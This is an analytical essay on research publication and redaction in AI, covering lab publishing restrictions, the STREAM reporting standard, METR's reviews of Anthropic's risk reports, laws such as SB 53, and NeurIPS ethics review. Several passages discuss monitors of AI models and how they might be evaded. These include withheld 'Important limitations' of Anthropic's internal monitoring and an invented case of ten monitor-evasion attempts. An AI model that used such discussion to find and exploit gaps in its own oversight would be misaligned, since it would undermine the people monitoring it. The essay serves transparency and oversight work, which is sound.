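In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, and said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that management sometimes held papers for up to six months and refused others that contained sensitive information about Gemini, Google's main family of models, or compared it unfavorably with competitors. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

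All three outlets repeated the same newspaper report, so their agreement does not confirm it. The report had seven sources, though, which is much stronger evidence than one aggrieved employee's account. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. Her company builds an AI tool for scientists, so it has an interest in a steady supply of open research.

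Some Meta researchers had a similar complaint that autumn, after the company added a review step for papers from its Fundamental AI Research lab, The Information reported. They saw the step as a new limit on their freedom to share work. It bothered Yann LeCun, who co-founded the lab, enough that he talked with colleagues about possibly quitting as its chief scientist. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company had "not prevented researchers from publishing," according to heise online's *FAIR*. Both accounts could be accurate, since an extra review can slow or discourage a paper without forbidding it.

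In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four sources, that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish research on the harm AI could do to the economy. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the company, had left in September. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. At least one other member of his team also left. According to Wired's summary, quoted in CleanTechnica (2025), OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. That reply does not settle the matter, because a team can take on more subjects and still avoid publishing bad news.

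The team's place in the company gives some reason for concern. It was part of Brundage's group, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI, until OpenAI moved it under a new chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. By late 2025, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Chatterji reported to Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs and a veteran of political damage control. An executive responsible for OpenAI's public standing was therefore in charge of researchers whose results could hurt that standing. This does not show that Lehane blocked a paper. The team did publish a finding that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day.

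Brundage described his departure from OpenAI more mildly than Gizmodo, which also presented it as a protest against the review process. He wrote that OpenAI was now so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he could not publish on every topic that mattered to him. He thought some constraints were reasonable in industry, but for him they had "become too much." He also wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he came to do. He could not say which reason was the most important.

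### Telling safety from commerce

Most of the disputed research was awkward for business, and nothing in the press accounts suggests that it would have helped anyone build a weapon. The research on OpenAI's models is harder to classify. If it described a way around their safeguards, DeepMind had a good safety reason to wait until OpenAI had fixed the problem. DeepMind may also have wanted to avoid a public quarrel with a competitor, which would have led to the same delay.

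OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, with OpenAI citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications." As with Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, readers could not tell which reason applied to which omission.

One way to tell whether a company withholds papers for safety or to protect its reputation is to compare papers that would teach an attacker the same things but differ in how they make the company look. Suppose staff submit 40 papers comparing the company's models with others on the same tests. The company publishes 18 of the 20 papers that favor it and 6 of the 20 that don't. Danger can't explain the gap, because the methods are the same. The company might answer that the unfavorable papers were weaker science, so an independent reviewer would need to read a sample of the rejected ones. METR has done something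 similar with the passages that Anthropic cut from its risk reports.

To judge whether a company holds back papers for safety or for competitive advantage, outsiders would need to know how many it refused and why. The company could disclose this without revealing what the papers contained. How a delay ends can also be a clue, though not a conclusive one. A safety delay usually ends when a specific problem is resolved, such as when a flaw is repaired, while a six-month embargo on a paper about model design looks more like a way to stay ahead of competitors. But security researchers also set fixed deadlines, to make vendors act.

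A company could also separate hazard decisions from business decisions. Hazard reviewers would consider only danger, as Conjecture's policy required, and managers who wanted to refuse a paper for business reasons would have to do so under their own names. This would make it harder to cite safety as the reason for withholding a trade secret.

### Reviewing earlier

Partnership on AI recommends that research leaders discuss possible harms while ideas are still forming, because researchers can change a plan more easily then than after they have spent months on a paper and want credit for it. It recommends closer scrutiny of work that has high-stakes uses or greatly advances the field. It also asks leaders to praise people who point out risks in their own work, because these people may otherwise fear losing funding or being beaten to publication while their paper is in review.

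Wasil and colleagues would like researchers to send reviewers a short proposal before they start, particularly before a large training run. Early review can reduce real hazards, but it can also make it harder to see when a company suppresses research to avoid embarrassment, unless the company keeps a record of the proposals it rejects. A company that refuses a finished paper on job losses leaves a draft that could leak and authors who may resign and talk to reporters, but there is no draft to leak if it never funded the study.

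### Giving the decision to a board

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could write a company's information hazard policy and review individual papers. It could assess a paper itself, check others' assessment, or commission one from outside. They think the value of this depends on the members' expertise and resources, and on whether the board's decisions bind the company. Other teams may also take less care once they know a board will review their work.

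Companies have ignored or abandoned such boards before. Google closed an outside advisory council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of its members. Nine of the 11 members of a board at Axon, which makes Tasers, resigned in 2022 after the company announced, without consulting them, that it planned to put Taser-equipped drones in schools. Their resignations drew attention because Axon's plan was public. If a company overrules its board on an unpublished paper, members who have signed confidentiality agreements may not be able to explain why they quit.

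Wasil and colleagues propose a more specialized Catastrophic Risk Review Board, modeled partly on the panel that advises the US government on dangerous biology. It would include at least one person from each of the company's technical safety, governance and security teams. Members would read the abstract, skim the paper and clear most submissions immediately. At the publication rates of the time, Wasil and colleagues expected only three to ten major decisions to need a full review. In a full review, the board would have perhaps two weeks to recommend publishing, changing or withholding the work.

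The company would decide whether these recommendations were binding. Wasil and colleagues concede that reviewers might fear retaliation for opposing a paper or model that their bosses were eager to release. The board would also be little help when a company wants secrecy, because it can object to publication but can't order it. It could not have made DeepMind publish a harmless paper that made Gemini look bad. The proposal also has the board weigh "corporate interests" along with catastrophic risk, which would again mix commercial and safety motives.

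### Written reasons and sealed papers

The board could work from a questionnaire. Wasil and colleagues ask authors to imagine that their publication led to a catastrophe, such as one with 1,000 deaths or $1 billion in losses, and to describe how it might have happened. If they can describe a plausible way, they should consider another form of release. Authors also have to say what would happen if every lab published this kind of work, whether the work would help careless competitors, and exactly what they want to release, when and to whom.

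Checklists have reduced fatal complications in surgery, but they work best where staff already take safety seriously. Wasil and colleagues warn that researchers may fill in a checklist as a formality, or use it to justify what they had already decided. Even a half-hearted answer has some value, though, because someone can later compare it with what the company did.

Their most unusual proposal covers hazardous results that a lab does not want to publish yet. The authors would write the paper, give it a digital timestamp and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a statement explaining the delay. They would release both when another team published something similar enough. If nobody did so within a set period, they could publish anyway. A team that thought the benefits outweighed the risks could appeal for an exemption, and the review board could decide. This is the clearest appeal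 process in any of these proposals.

The timestamp is meant to protect the authors' claim to the discovery. Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs in a similar way in the 17th century, by publishing it as an anagram, *ceiiinosssttuv*, which he later unscrambled as *ut tensio, sic vis* ("as the extension, so the force"). Wasil and colleagues admit that the two teams would probably still split the credit, and that people could argue over what counts as similar.

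The scheme fits a company's incentives better than the others because it offers recognition in return for silence. It would also give outsiders a reason that the company wrote down before it knew the outcome. But if no one else made the discovery, a company that preferred secrecy could leave a paper in the repository indefinitely. The trigger is also risky for some material. A second paper on a new training method does little to intensify the race once a rival has published the method, but if a rival has published part of a method for making a pathogen, a second account could confirm that it works and supply the missing steps, so reviewers would have to judge it afresh.

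Some researchers avoid the company's review by working elsewhere, as Brundage decided to do. OpenAI has since invited outside economists to study the effects of AI through its *Economic Research Exchange*, which took applications until July 2026. The program selects proposals for both rigor and fit with its priorities, so the company still influences which questions get studied. The findings' independence depends on the contracts, especially on whether the economists can publish an unwelcome result without OpenAI's consent.

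## Redaction in system cards and risk reports

A company with doubts about a research paper can choose not to publish it. System cards and risk reports are harder to hold back, because customers and governments expect them, and a card without a chapter on biological weapons would make readers wonder how the tests went. So developers usually cut passages and publish the rest. Readers then judge the model by the remaining text, so a reviewer has to consider whether a cut removes the danger and whether it leaves a false impression.

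### Reporting a test without its contents

Suppose a developer asks its model 48 questions about laboratory work with viruses, and the model answers 34 correctly. The system card could report only the score, 71%. An attacker would learn no virology from that number, but other readers couldn't tell from it whether the model can guide a beginner through dangerous work or the questions came from an undergraduate textbook.

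The developer can describe the test in general terms. If it discloses that the questions concern experiments that went wrong and that practicing virologists scored 40%, readers can see that the result is serious without learning a technique. The developer can also print one question and its answer with the organism and the decisive steps blacked out, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study of AI help with biological threats. Or it can let an outsider review the whole test under a confidentiality agreement and state publicly whether the summary is fair. For nuclear questions, that outsider may have to be a government body, such as the US nuclear agency that has worked with Anthropic.

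A developer that shares unredacted reports privately also relies on the security of every reader, because the full text could leak from any of them. In August 2026, the evaluator METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

The developer also has to decide whether to show where it made cuts. With a black bar or a bracketed note, readers know to be careful about that passage, and the length of the gap suggests how much is missing. But the mark also creates the attention hazard described earlier. Unmarked cuts give an adversary no such hint, but honest readers may take the passage as complete. A compromise is to state at the front of the document how many passages are missing and on what subjects, without marking where they were.

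### The STREAM standard

In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues from METR, GovAI, Stanford and SecureBio, which designs biological tests for AI models, proposed a common format for these descriptions, called STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports"). *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists 28 things that a developer should report about its chemical and biological tests. The group consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

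The criteria fall into six groups:

| Group | Examples of what the developer should report |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | Which attacker and which ability the test concerns; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | Number of questions; who or what graded the answers, and how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation | Exact model version; which safeguards were active; how testers got the model to do its best |
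| Model performance | Average and best scores; margins of error; number of runs |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, or why no such comparison was possible |
| Interpretation | What the results imply; what evidence would have changed the conclusion; any notable disagreements |

Most of this information is not hazardous. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the first group with a hypothetical attacker who has at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000. In their example, the developer states before the test that a score below 60%, the level of human novices, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would be only weak evidence of danger and would call for more tests. Readers who know this can interpret the result without seeing the questions.

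Each criterion has a minimum requirement worth half a point and a fuller one worth a whole point. For the sample question criterion, the minimum is one test item with an answer. The developer may redact major parts of both if what remains shows how complex the task is. To get the full point, the developer must also say whether the sample is typical of the test.

McCaslin and colleagues wrote a model answer to show how this would look. Brackets replace the pathogen, the gene and the change to it. A note replaces the procedure and gives its length as four steps of about 600 words. Another note replaces about 450 words on containment. The developer adds that the question is at the 54th percentile for difficulty. Readers learn that the test demands long, detailed protocols and that this question is about average in difficulty. An attacker learns the headings of a good answer, which is a mild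 case of Bostrom's template hazard.

Some details are too sensitive to publish even in this form. Examples include little-known facts about particular pathogens and detailed help with a critical step in an attack. Under STREAM, the developer should leave such details out, give them to an independent party such as a government AI safety institute, and print a statement from that party in the report. The report loses no points for this. Developers can do the same for any other criterion where publication would be against the public interest, whether or not STREAM flags it as sensitive.

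The exception also covers proprietary methods, so a company can use it to withhold trade secrets. This is less of a concern than in the joint justifications described earlier, because an outside reviewer has seen the missing text and can object if the cut hides something important. However, the developer picks the reviewer. A statement that "we reviewed the omitted material" is much less useful than an account of what the reviewer saw, which question it answered and whether the public summary is fair.

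STREAM grades only how tests are reported, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe. The first version also applies only to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Trials in which people attempt a task with and without a model need further rules, and STREAM offers only preliminary guidance for them.

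### How three reports from 2025 compared

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports dated from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed available.

| Report | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Share |
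|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | Laboratory protocols, open-ended | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its two best-documented tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

The totals differ because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test, such as those that human experts grade. The shares also overstate how well the reports meet the criteria, since they count a half-met criterion the same as a fully met one. On STREAM's point scale, 11 out of 20 criteria met at least halfway could earn from 5.5 to 11 points.

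Reed and colleagues found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the three reports, and eight of those were fully met. The companies could therefore have improved a good deal by copying one another. None met the other seven criteria. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or specific conditions that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

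Safety concerns explain only some of these gaps. A sample question could contain dangerous material, and a description of elicitation might help an attacker or a competitor. A statement of what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion seems much harder to misuse.

Google's report also left out human expert scores that were already public. It showed that Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than earlier Gemini models, but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added the expert scores, they found that the model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Leaving out the scores protected nobody, and it kept readers of the original chart from seeing that the model performed at this level.

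Test formats can mislead readers in a similar way. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio had both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI disclosed which version it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after OpenAI's report came out. Still, readers who saw equal scores could easily have concluded that o3 knew no more about virology than o1.

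The Claude 4 report describes a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons and the steps of making them, but gives no example. Danger is a more believable reason for this omission, but it left readers unable to tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan a project. One redacted question would have shown which, and would have done little to spoil the test for later models, the other reason developers keep questions private.

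The grades involve judgment, and the three authors accept that a reasonable person could grade some items differently. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, though only one made the first assessment of Gemini. The three authors then settled disagreements together. They sent their findings to the companies for comment, but all three had helped write STREAM.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 partly supports this. It gives a threshold for its virology scores and defines the scale for the biologists' ratings, the kind of detail that Ho and Berg had found missing from an earlier Anthropic card. But it gives no example of what earned a given rating. These are a few items from one card, and measuring how far the field has moved would require fully grading the late 2026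 cards from all three companies.

### What Anthropic cuts from its risk reports

Redaction is harder in a risk report than in a chapter of test results because a risk report is an argument whose later steps depend on earlier ones. In the August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report*, the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings rests on eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly. Others are that Anthropic would probably limit the harm if a model did act against its developer's wishes. Redacting evidence for one claim can change how much the argument depends on the others.

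Anthropic redacted some details of how it monitors internal use of its models. The public table of contents lists an appendix on this monitoring, including a subsection called "Important limitations", but the specific weaknesses appear only in the unredacted version. According to the blog ai.rud.is (2026), Anthropic withheld these details to keep them out of search indexes and training data.

An unusual reason to redact a passage is to keep it out of AI training data, since reviewers normally have human attackers in mind. AI developers train models on text from the web, so a future model could learn about gaps in its own monitoring from a published report. This risk remains even if most human readers are harmless, because a single blog post quoting the passage could put it into the training data of several companies. The report's publisher could still share the passage with trusted people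 who agree to keep it offline.

Anthropic also left much that is embarrassing to it in the public version. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, discusses sections on training a model directly on misaligned behavior during a production run and on agents with unrestricted, unmonitored access to sensitive resources. Readers still can't tell from the published incidents how bad the unpublished details are.

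METR has checked these reports more often than any other outsider mentioned here. Its list of posts shows five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, or sections of them, between October 2025 and November 2026. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. This arrangement is the most useful for a reviewer, who can compare the two and judge whether a reader of the public version would reach the same conclusion. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic again shared the unredacted text, and METR discussed the redactions along with Anthropic's argument.

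A reviewer may also need a lot of other information. For its later review of the February 2026 report, METR had a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions about particular passages. METR also tried to indicate wherever private evidence had influenced its conclusions, which helps public readers see which parts of the verdict they have to take on trust.

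### The examples that changed METR's view

An outsider who has read the private version of a report can say whether the public version is misleading. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes did this in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight.

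Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

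A public reader and a METR reviewer could therefore agree that risk was low in July 2026 and still expect different things of the next model. Someone who trusts the monitoring would expect it to catch a more capable model too, while someone who thinks the current models are too limited to do much harm would worry more with each release.

The redactions could have this effect even if they were honest. Reviewers who look for hazards will cut more safeguard failures than successes, because an attacker, or a model, can learn from a detailed account of a failure how to get past the safeguard. In an invented example, a draft describes ten attempts to evade a monitor, which caught six and missed four. A careful reviewer removes three of the misses because they reveal working methods, and keeps all six catches. The public version then shows six catches in seven attempts, or 86%, when the true figure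 is 60%.

The company could correct this without restoring any of the examples by saying that it tested ten attempts, caught six, and has withheld the details of three misses. Those totals reveal no hazardous details. STREAM takes a similar approach to test questions by having the developer state how typical its one sample is. Both solutions work only if whoever makes the cuts also considers what the remaining examples would lead a reader to believe.

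### A conclusion without its evidence

Two weeks later METR published a much larger and much more heavily redacted study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Researchers examined internal data and interviewed staff to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. They concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

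METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

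Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, publicly defended the cuts. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but wrote that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive. He said publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought the company had made the right decision and said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

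His safety argument is the same as the one behind Conjecture's policy, and it is serious if a faster race is dangerous. But the redaction also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Readers can't separate the two motives, because the redaction serves both. Comparing flattering papers with unflattering ones, as suggested earlier, wouldn't help, because the objection is to publishing the useful part.

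Readers lose more from these redactions than from those in a typical system card. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. A trusted reader's summary can replace clear evidence fairly well, but when experts could interpret the evidence differently, outsiders need to see it themselves to know whether they would have reached the same conclusion. Researchers who want reproducible safety claims would find little they could use in this assessment.

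The public and private versions of the August risk report also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work. The public version said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

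The public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and that Anthropic thought it might already have crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A redaction mark would not have helped a public reader much here, because it shows that words are missing but not whether they would make the claim more or less reassuring. "Close to 2, and possibly above it" would have been as safe to publish as "not yet 2", unless the exact rate was itself the secret.

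### What outside evaluators may publish

METR could tell the public about these differences only because its agreements allowed it to. The terms have varied between projects, even with the same company in the same month.

| Project | The company's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5, 2025 | OpenAI reviewed the text before publication | METR cut some details and later listed them |
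| METR's review on misalignment, October 20, 2026 | Anthropic could redact any part or veto the whole | No redactions |
| METR's assessment of research speed, November 5, 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |
| METR staff embedded at Anthropic, announced October 15, 2026 | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions | New terms |
| Four assessors embedded at OpenAI, announced in November 2026 | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays | New terms |

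The strength of a company's rights over a report does not predict how much it will cut. Anthropic had its greatest power over the misalignment review but removed nothing from it, even though the review sharply criticized Anthropic's evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes, mostly to wording, after the company commented, and changed no conclusions. But a reviewer who knows that the company can veto a report may write more cautiously, and outsiders would not see that.

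For the assessment of research speed, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had used its right to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR puts this information in a short statement at the top of its reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no company redacted anything important to the conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text. Readers can use this statement to quickly judge how far to trust the rest of the report.

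A list of the cuts is better still, where the subject allows it. After METR evaluated GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR answered a reader's question by listing what it had removed: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He considered review by OpenAI reasonable for this kind of publication, which METR did not intend as robust formal oversight.

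That qualification applies less to the newer arrangements, which are meant to be closer to oversight. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. METR's November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions don't show how the new terms will work.

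Much will depend on what "narrow" covers. Removing a dangerous protocol or a customer's name is a narrow redaction. If the term also covers anything that might help a rival move faster, embedded staff who study research speed could lose most of their evidence, as METR did in November. Readers could see how a company applies the term if it published, with each report, the number of passages it removed and the reason for each.

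OpenAI announced its own program a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and each works within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information, which could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor sees. OpenAI can also ask for a delay, which may be justified if, for example, a flaw in the monitoring hasn't been fixed. But a delay can have much the same effect as a veto if it lasts until the company has replaced the model, so it matters whether the assessor may refuse the request and publish anyway.

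### What the law says about cuts

Evaluators' rights come from contracts, but lawmakers have begun to set rules for developers' documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of models trained with the most computing power to publish a transparency report with each new model. The largest of these companies must also publish a safety framework. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

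New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to rewrite it to resemble California's law. The rewritten act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It appears to adopt California's redaction clause, so the New York column below gives the original wording for comparison.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | EU code of practice |
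|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted grounds | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with law | Public safety, trade secrets, employee or customer privacy, information that law makes confidential or controls | Keeping safeguards effective; sensitive commercial information |
| Must the developer explain a cut? | Yes, its character and justification, as far as the reason for the cut allows | No | No |
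| Who gets the full text? | Nobody automatically | State attorney general and homeland security division on request, with only the cuts that federal law requires | The EU's AI Office, with only the cuts that national security law requires |
| How long must the developer keep it? | Five years | As long as the model is in use, plus five years | At least ten years after the model goes on the market |

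California's rules give the public more information than Europe's do, but give officials less. Californians are entitled to a document in which any redactions are explained, but no official routinely sees the redacted text. European officials receive the developer's full report on a model's risks, while the public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce those risks. If New York follows California, its officials will lose the standing access to nearly complete text that the original act would have given them.

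In California, the company behind the opening section's invented system card could cut the biology answer for public safety and the training proportions as a trade secret, but it would have to state the cuts and its reasons in general terms. It would have trouble justifying the removal of the nine days without monitoring, because protecting a company's reputation isn't a permitted ground. It might argue that the passage would help an intruder, but that argument is weak once the monitoring system is running again. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If the company cut the nine days and then described its monitoring as continuous, that description could break this rule even if nobody questioned the cut.

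Under the EU code, the company could leave all of these items out of its public summary without marking the omissions. It would be up to the AI Office to notice them. The office should receive the full report by the time the model goes on the European market, so it could compare the two versions much as METR did with Anthropic's, provided it has staff with the time and expertise.

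## Screening by conferences, journals and preprint servers

Most AI papers never reach the AI Office or any other official. The first outsiders with any power over them are usually volunteers who review for a conference, since AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. One of the largest, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), received 21,575 submissions for its 2025 meeting and had 21,921 technical reviewers, plus 641 ethics reviewers for the papers that raised concerns (NeurIPS, 2025).

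### From submission to decision

The current NeurIPS handbook (2026) requires authors to complete a checklist on reproducibility, research ethics and effects on society. It does not require a separate section on broader impacts, and authors may discuss possible harms anywhere in the paper.

Technical reviewers then judge the paper, and any of them can flag it for ethics review. Ethics reviewers only advise, describing the risks and suggesting changes such as a fuller discussion of misuse or limits on who can get the data. NeurIPS (2026) explains in its call for volunteers that the program committee alone accepts or rejects papers, and that it rejects on ethical grounds only in rare cases of gross violation. When it has done so, it has given the authors guidance and invited them to resubmit. The conference doesn't publicly label flagged papers, which avoids drawing attention to a hazard but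 also keeps outsiders from learning how often reviewers find one.

Under its ethical rules, NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Authors who expose a security flaw should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. Those who release a model with a high risk of misuse should add safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. But authors should also give enough information for others to reproduce their results, which for the protein model could mean code, data and the trained model itself. A description of the code may be enough, so authors have some room to withhold material, but the handbook has no rule on whether safeguards or reproducibility should come first.

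Peer review also spreads a hazardous draft, because several strangers read it before anyone can flag it. NeurIPS requires reviewers to keep submissions confidential and not to share them with AI systems it hasn't approved. Confidentiality therefore depends on thousands of volunteers, whereas the company in the invented case relied on one virologist under contract.

### From the impact statement to the checklist

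NeurIPS introduced ethics review in 2020, after critics on social media attacked a few papers from the previous year's meeting. One of them described a system that generated a picture of a person's face from a recording of their voice. Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on interviews with AI researchers, traces the idea of ethics review to a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and colleagues. They wanted computer scientists to use peer review, which every paper already goes through, to make authors face the downsides of their work.

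In 2020 the conference required authors to add a statement on their work's broader impact, good and bad. About nine in ten wrote one instead of declaring that the question didn't apply, and the average statement was seven sentences long. Ethics reviewers saw only flagged papers that were likely to be accepted. They reviewed 13, and the conference rejected four.

The 2021 organizers replaced the compulsory statement with the checklist and issued ethics guidelines that covered the handling of personal data at length (NeurIPS, 2021). They also sent every flagged paper to ethics reviewers, whatever its chances of acceptance. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) described the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive" in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*.

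| Year | Submissions | Flagged | Share | Outcomes disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (main track) | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 8 accepted on conditions, 1 rejected |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 4 dataset papers recommended for rejection or conditional acceptance |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | None |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | None |

The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023) and those for 2024 from NeurIPS (2024). The 2022 count is uncertain because that year's ethics chairs gave a total of 500. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected only one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because its authors could not have made the required changes before the final version was due. The organizers did not rule its contents too dangerous to read.

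### What reviewers flag, and what they miss

In 2021 reviewers could flag a paper under seven headings, none of which mentioned weapons. Of the 105 ethics reviewers, 92 had expertise in discrimination and bias and 34 in privacy and security. A paper describing how to make a pathogen would probably have come under "inappropriate potential applications", for which the form gave the example of human rights. The common problem closest to a weapons or hacking hazard that year was that some authors had attacked publicly deployed systems without properly warning the owners before publication.

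Whether a paper was flagged depended heavily on who read it. In an experiment that year, NeurIPS gave 882 submissions to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other did too was about 13%. Careless flags explain part of this disagreement, since two committees rarely make the same random mistake. Among flagged papers that two ethics reviewers read, both reviewers found no ethical issue in about 35%, and they disagreed on another 26%. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers because they thought the results were badly presented.

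Bengio and colleagues could not measure how many papers with ethical issues no one had flagged. Late in the process, the organizers searched submissions for certain keywords and found unflagged papers on surveillance and on generating faces and voices. Luccioni, Raji and colleagues used the same method the next year, as described in *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (2022). They also found no apparent ethical issue in 103 of the 419 flagged main-track papers and 50 of the 81 flagged papers on datasets and benchmarks.

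The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, tries to remove unwarranted ethics flags earlier. Its reviewers must justify each flag, and ethics chairs sort the flagged papers before anyone writes a full ethics review. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn that too many flags burden the process and may delay valuable research. In ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the chairs count 391 flagged papers, of which 75 needed a full ethics review and four received a recommendation to reject. ACL's North American chapter had an even higher flag rate in its first year of ethics review. NAACL (2021) sent 143 of 1,797 main-track papers, or 8%, to its ethics committee. According to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), the conference conditionally accepted seven papers and later rejected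 one. Most of the conditions concerned research on human subjects and the terms of data collection.

The other two big machine learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, asked for less when Shevlane described them in 2022. ICLR encouraged an ethics statement and let reviewers flag papers, while ICML expected authors to point out and address any risks.

### Why ethics review seldom stops a paper

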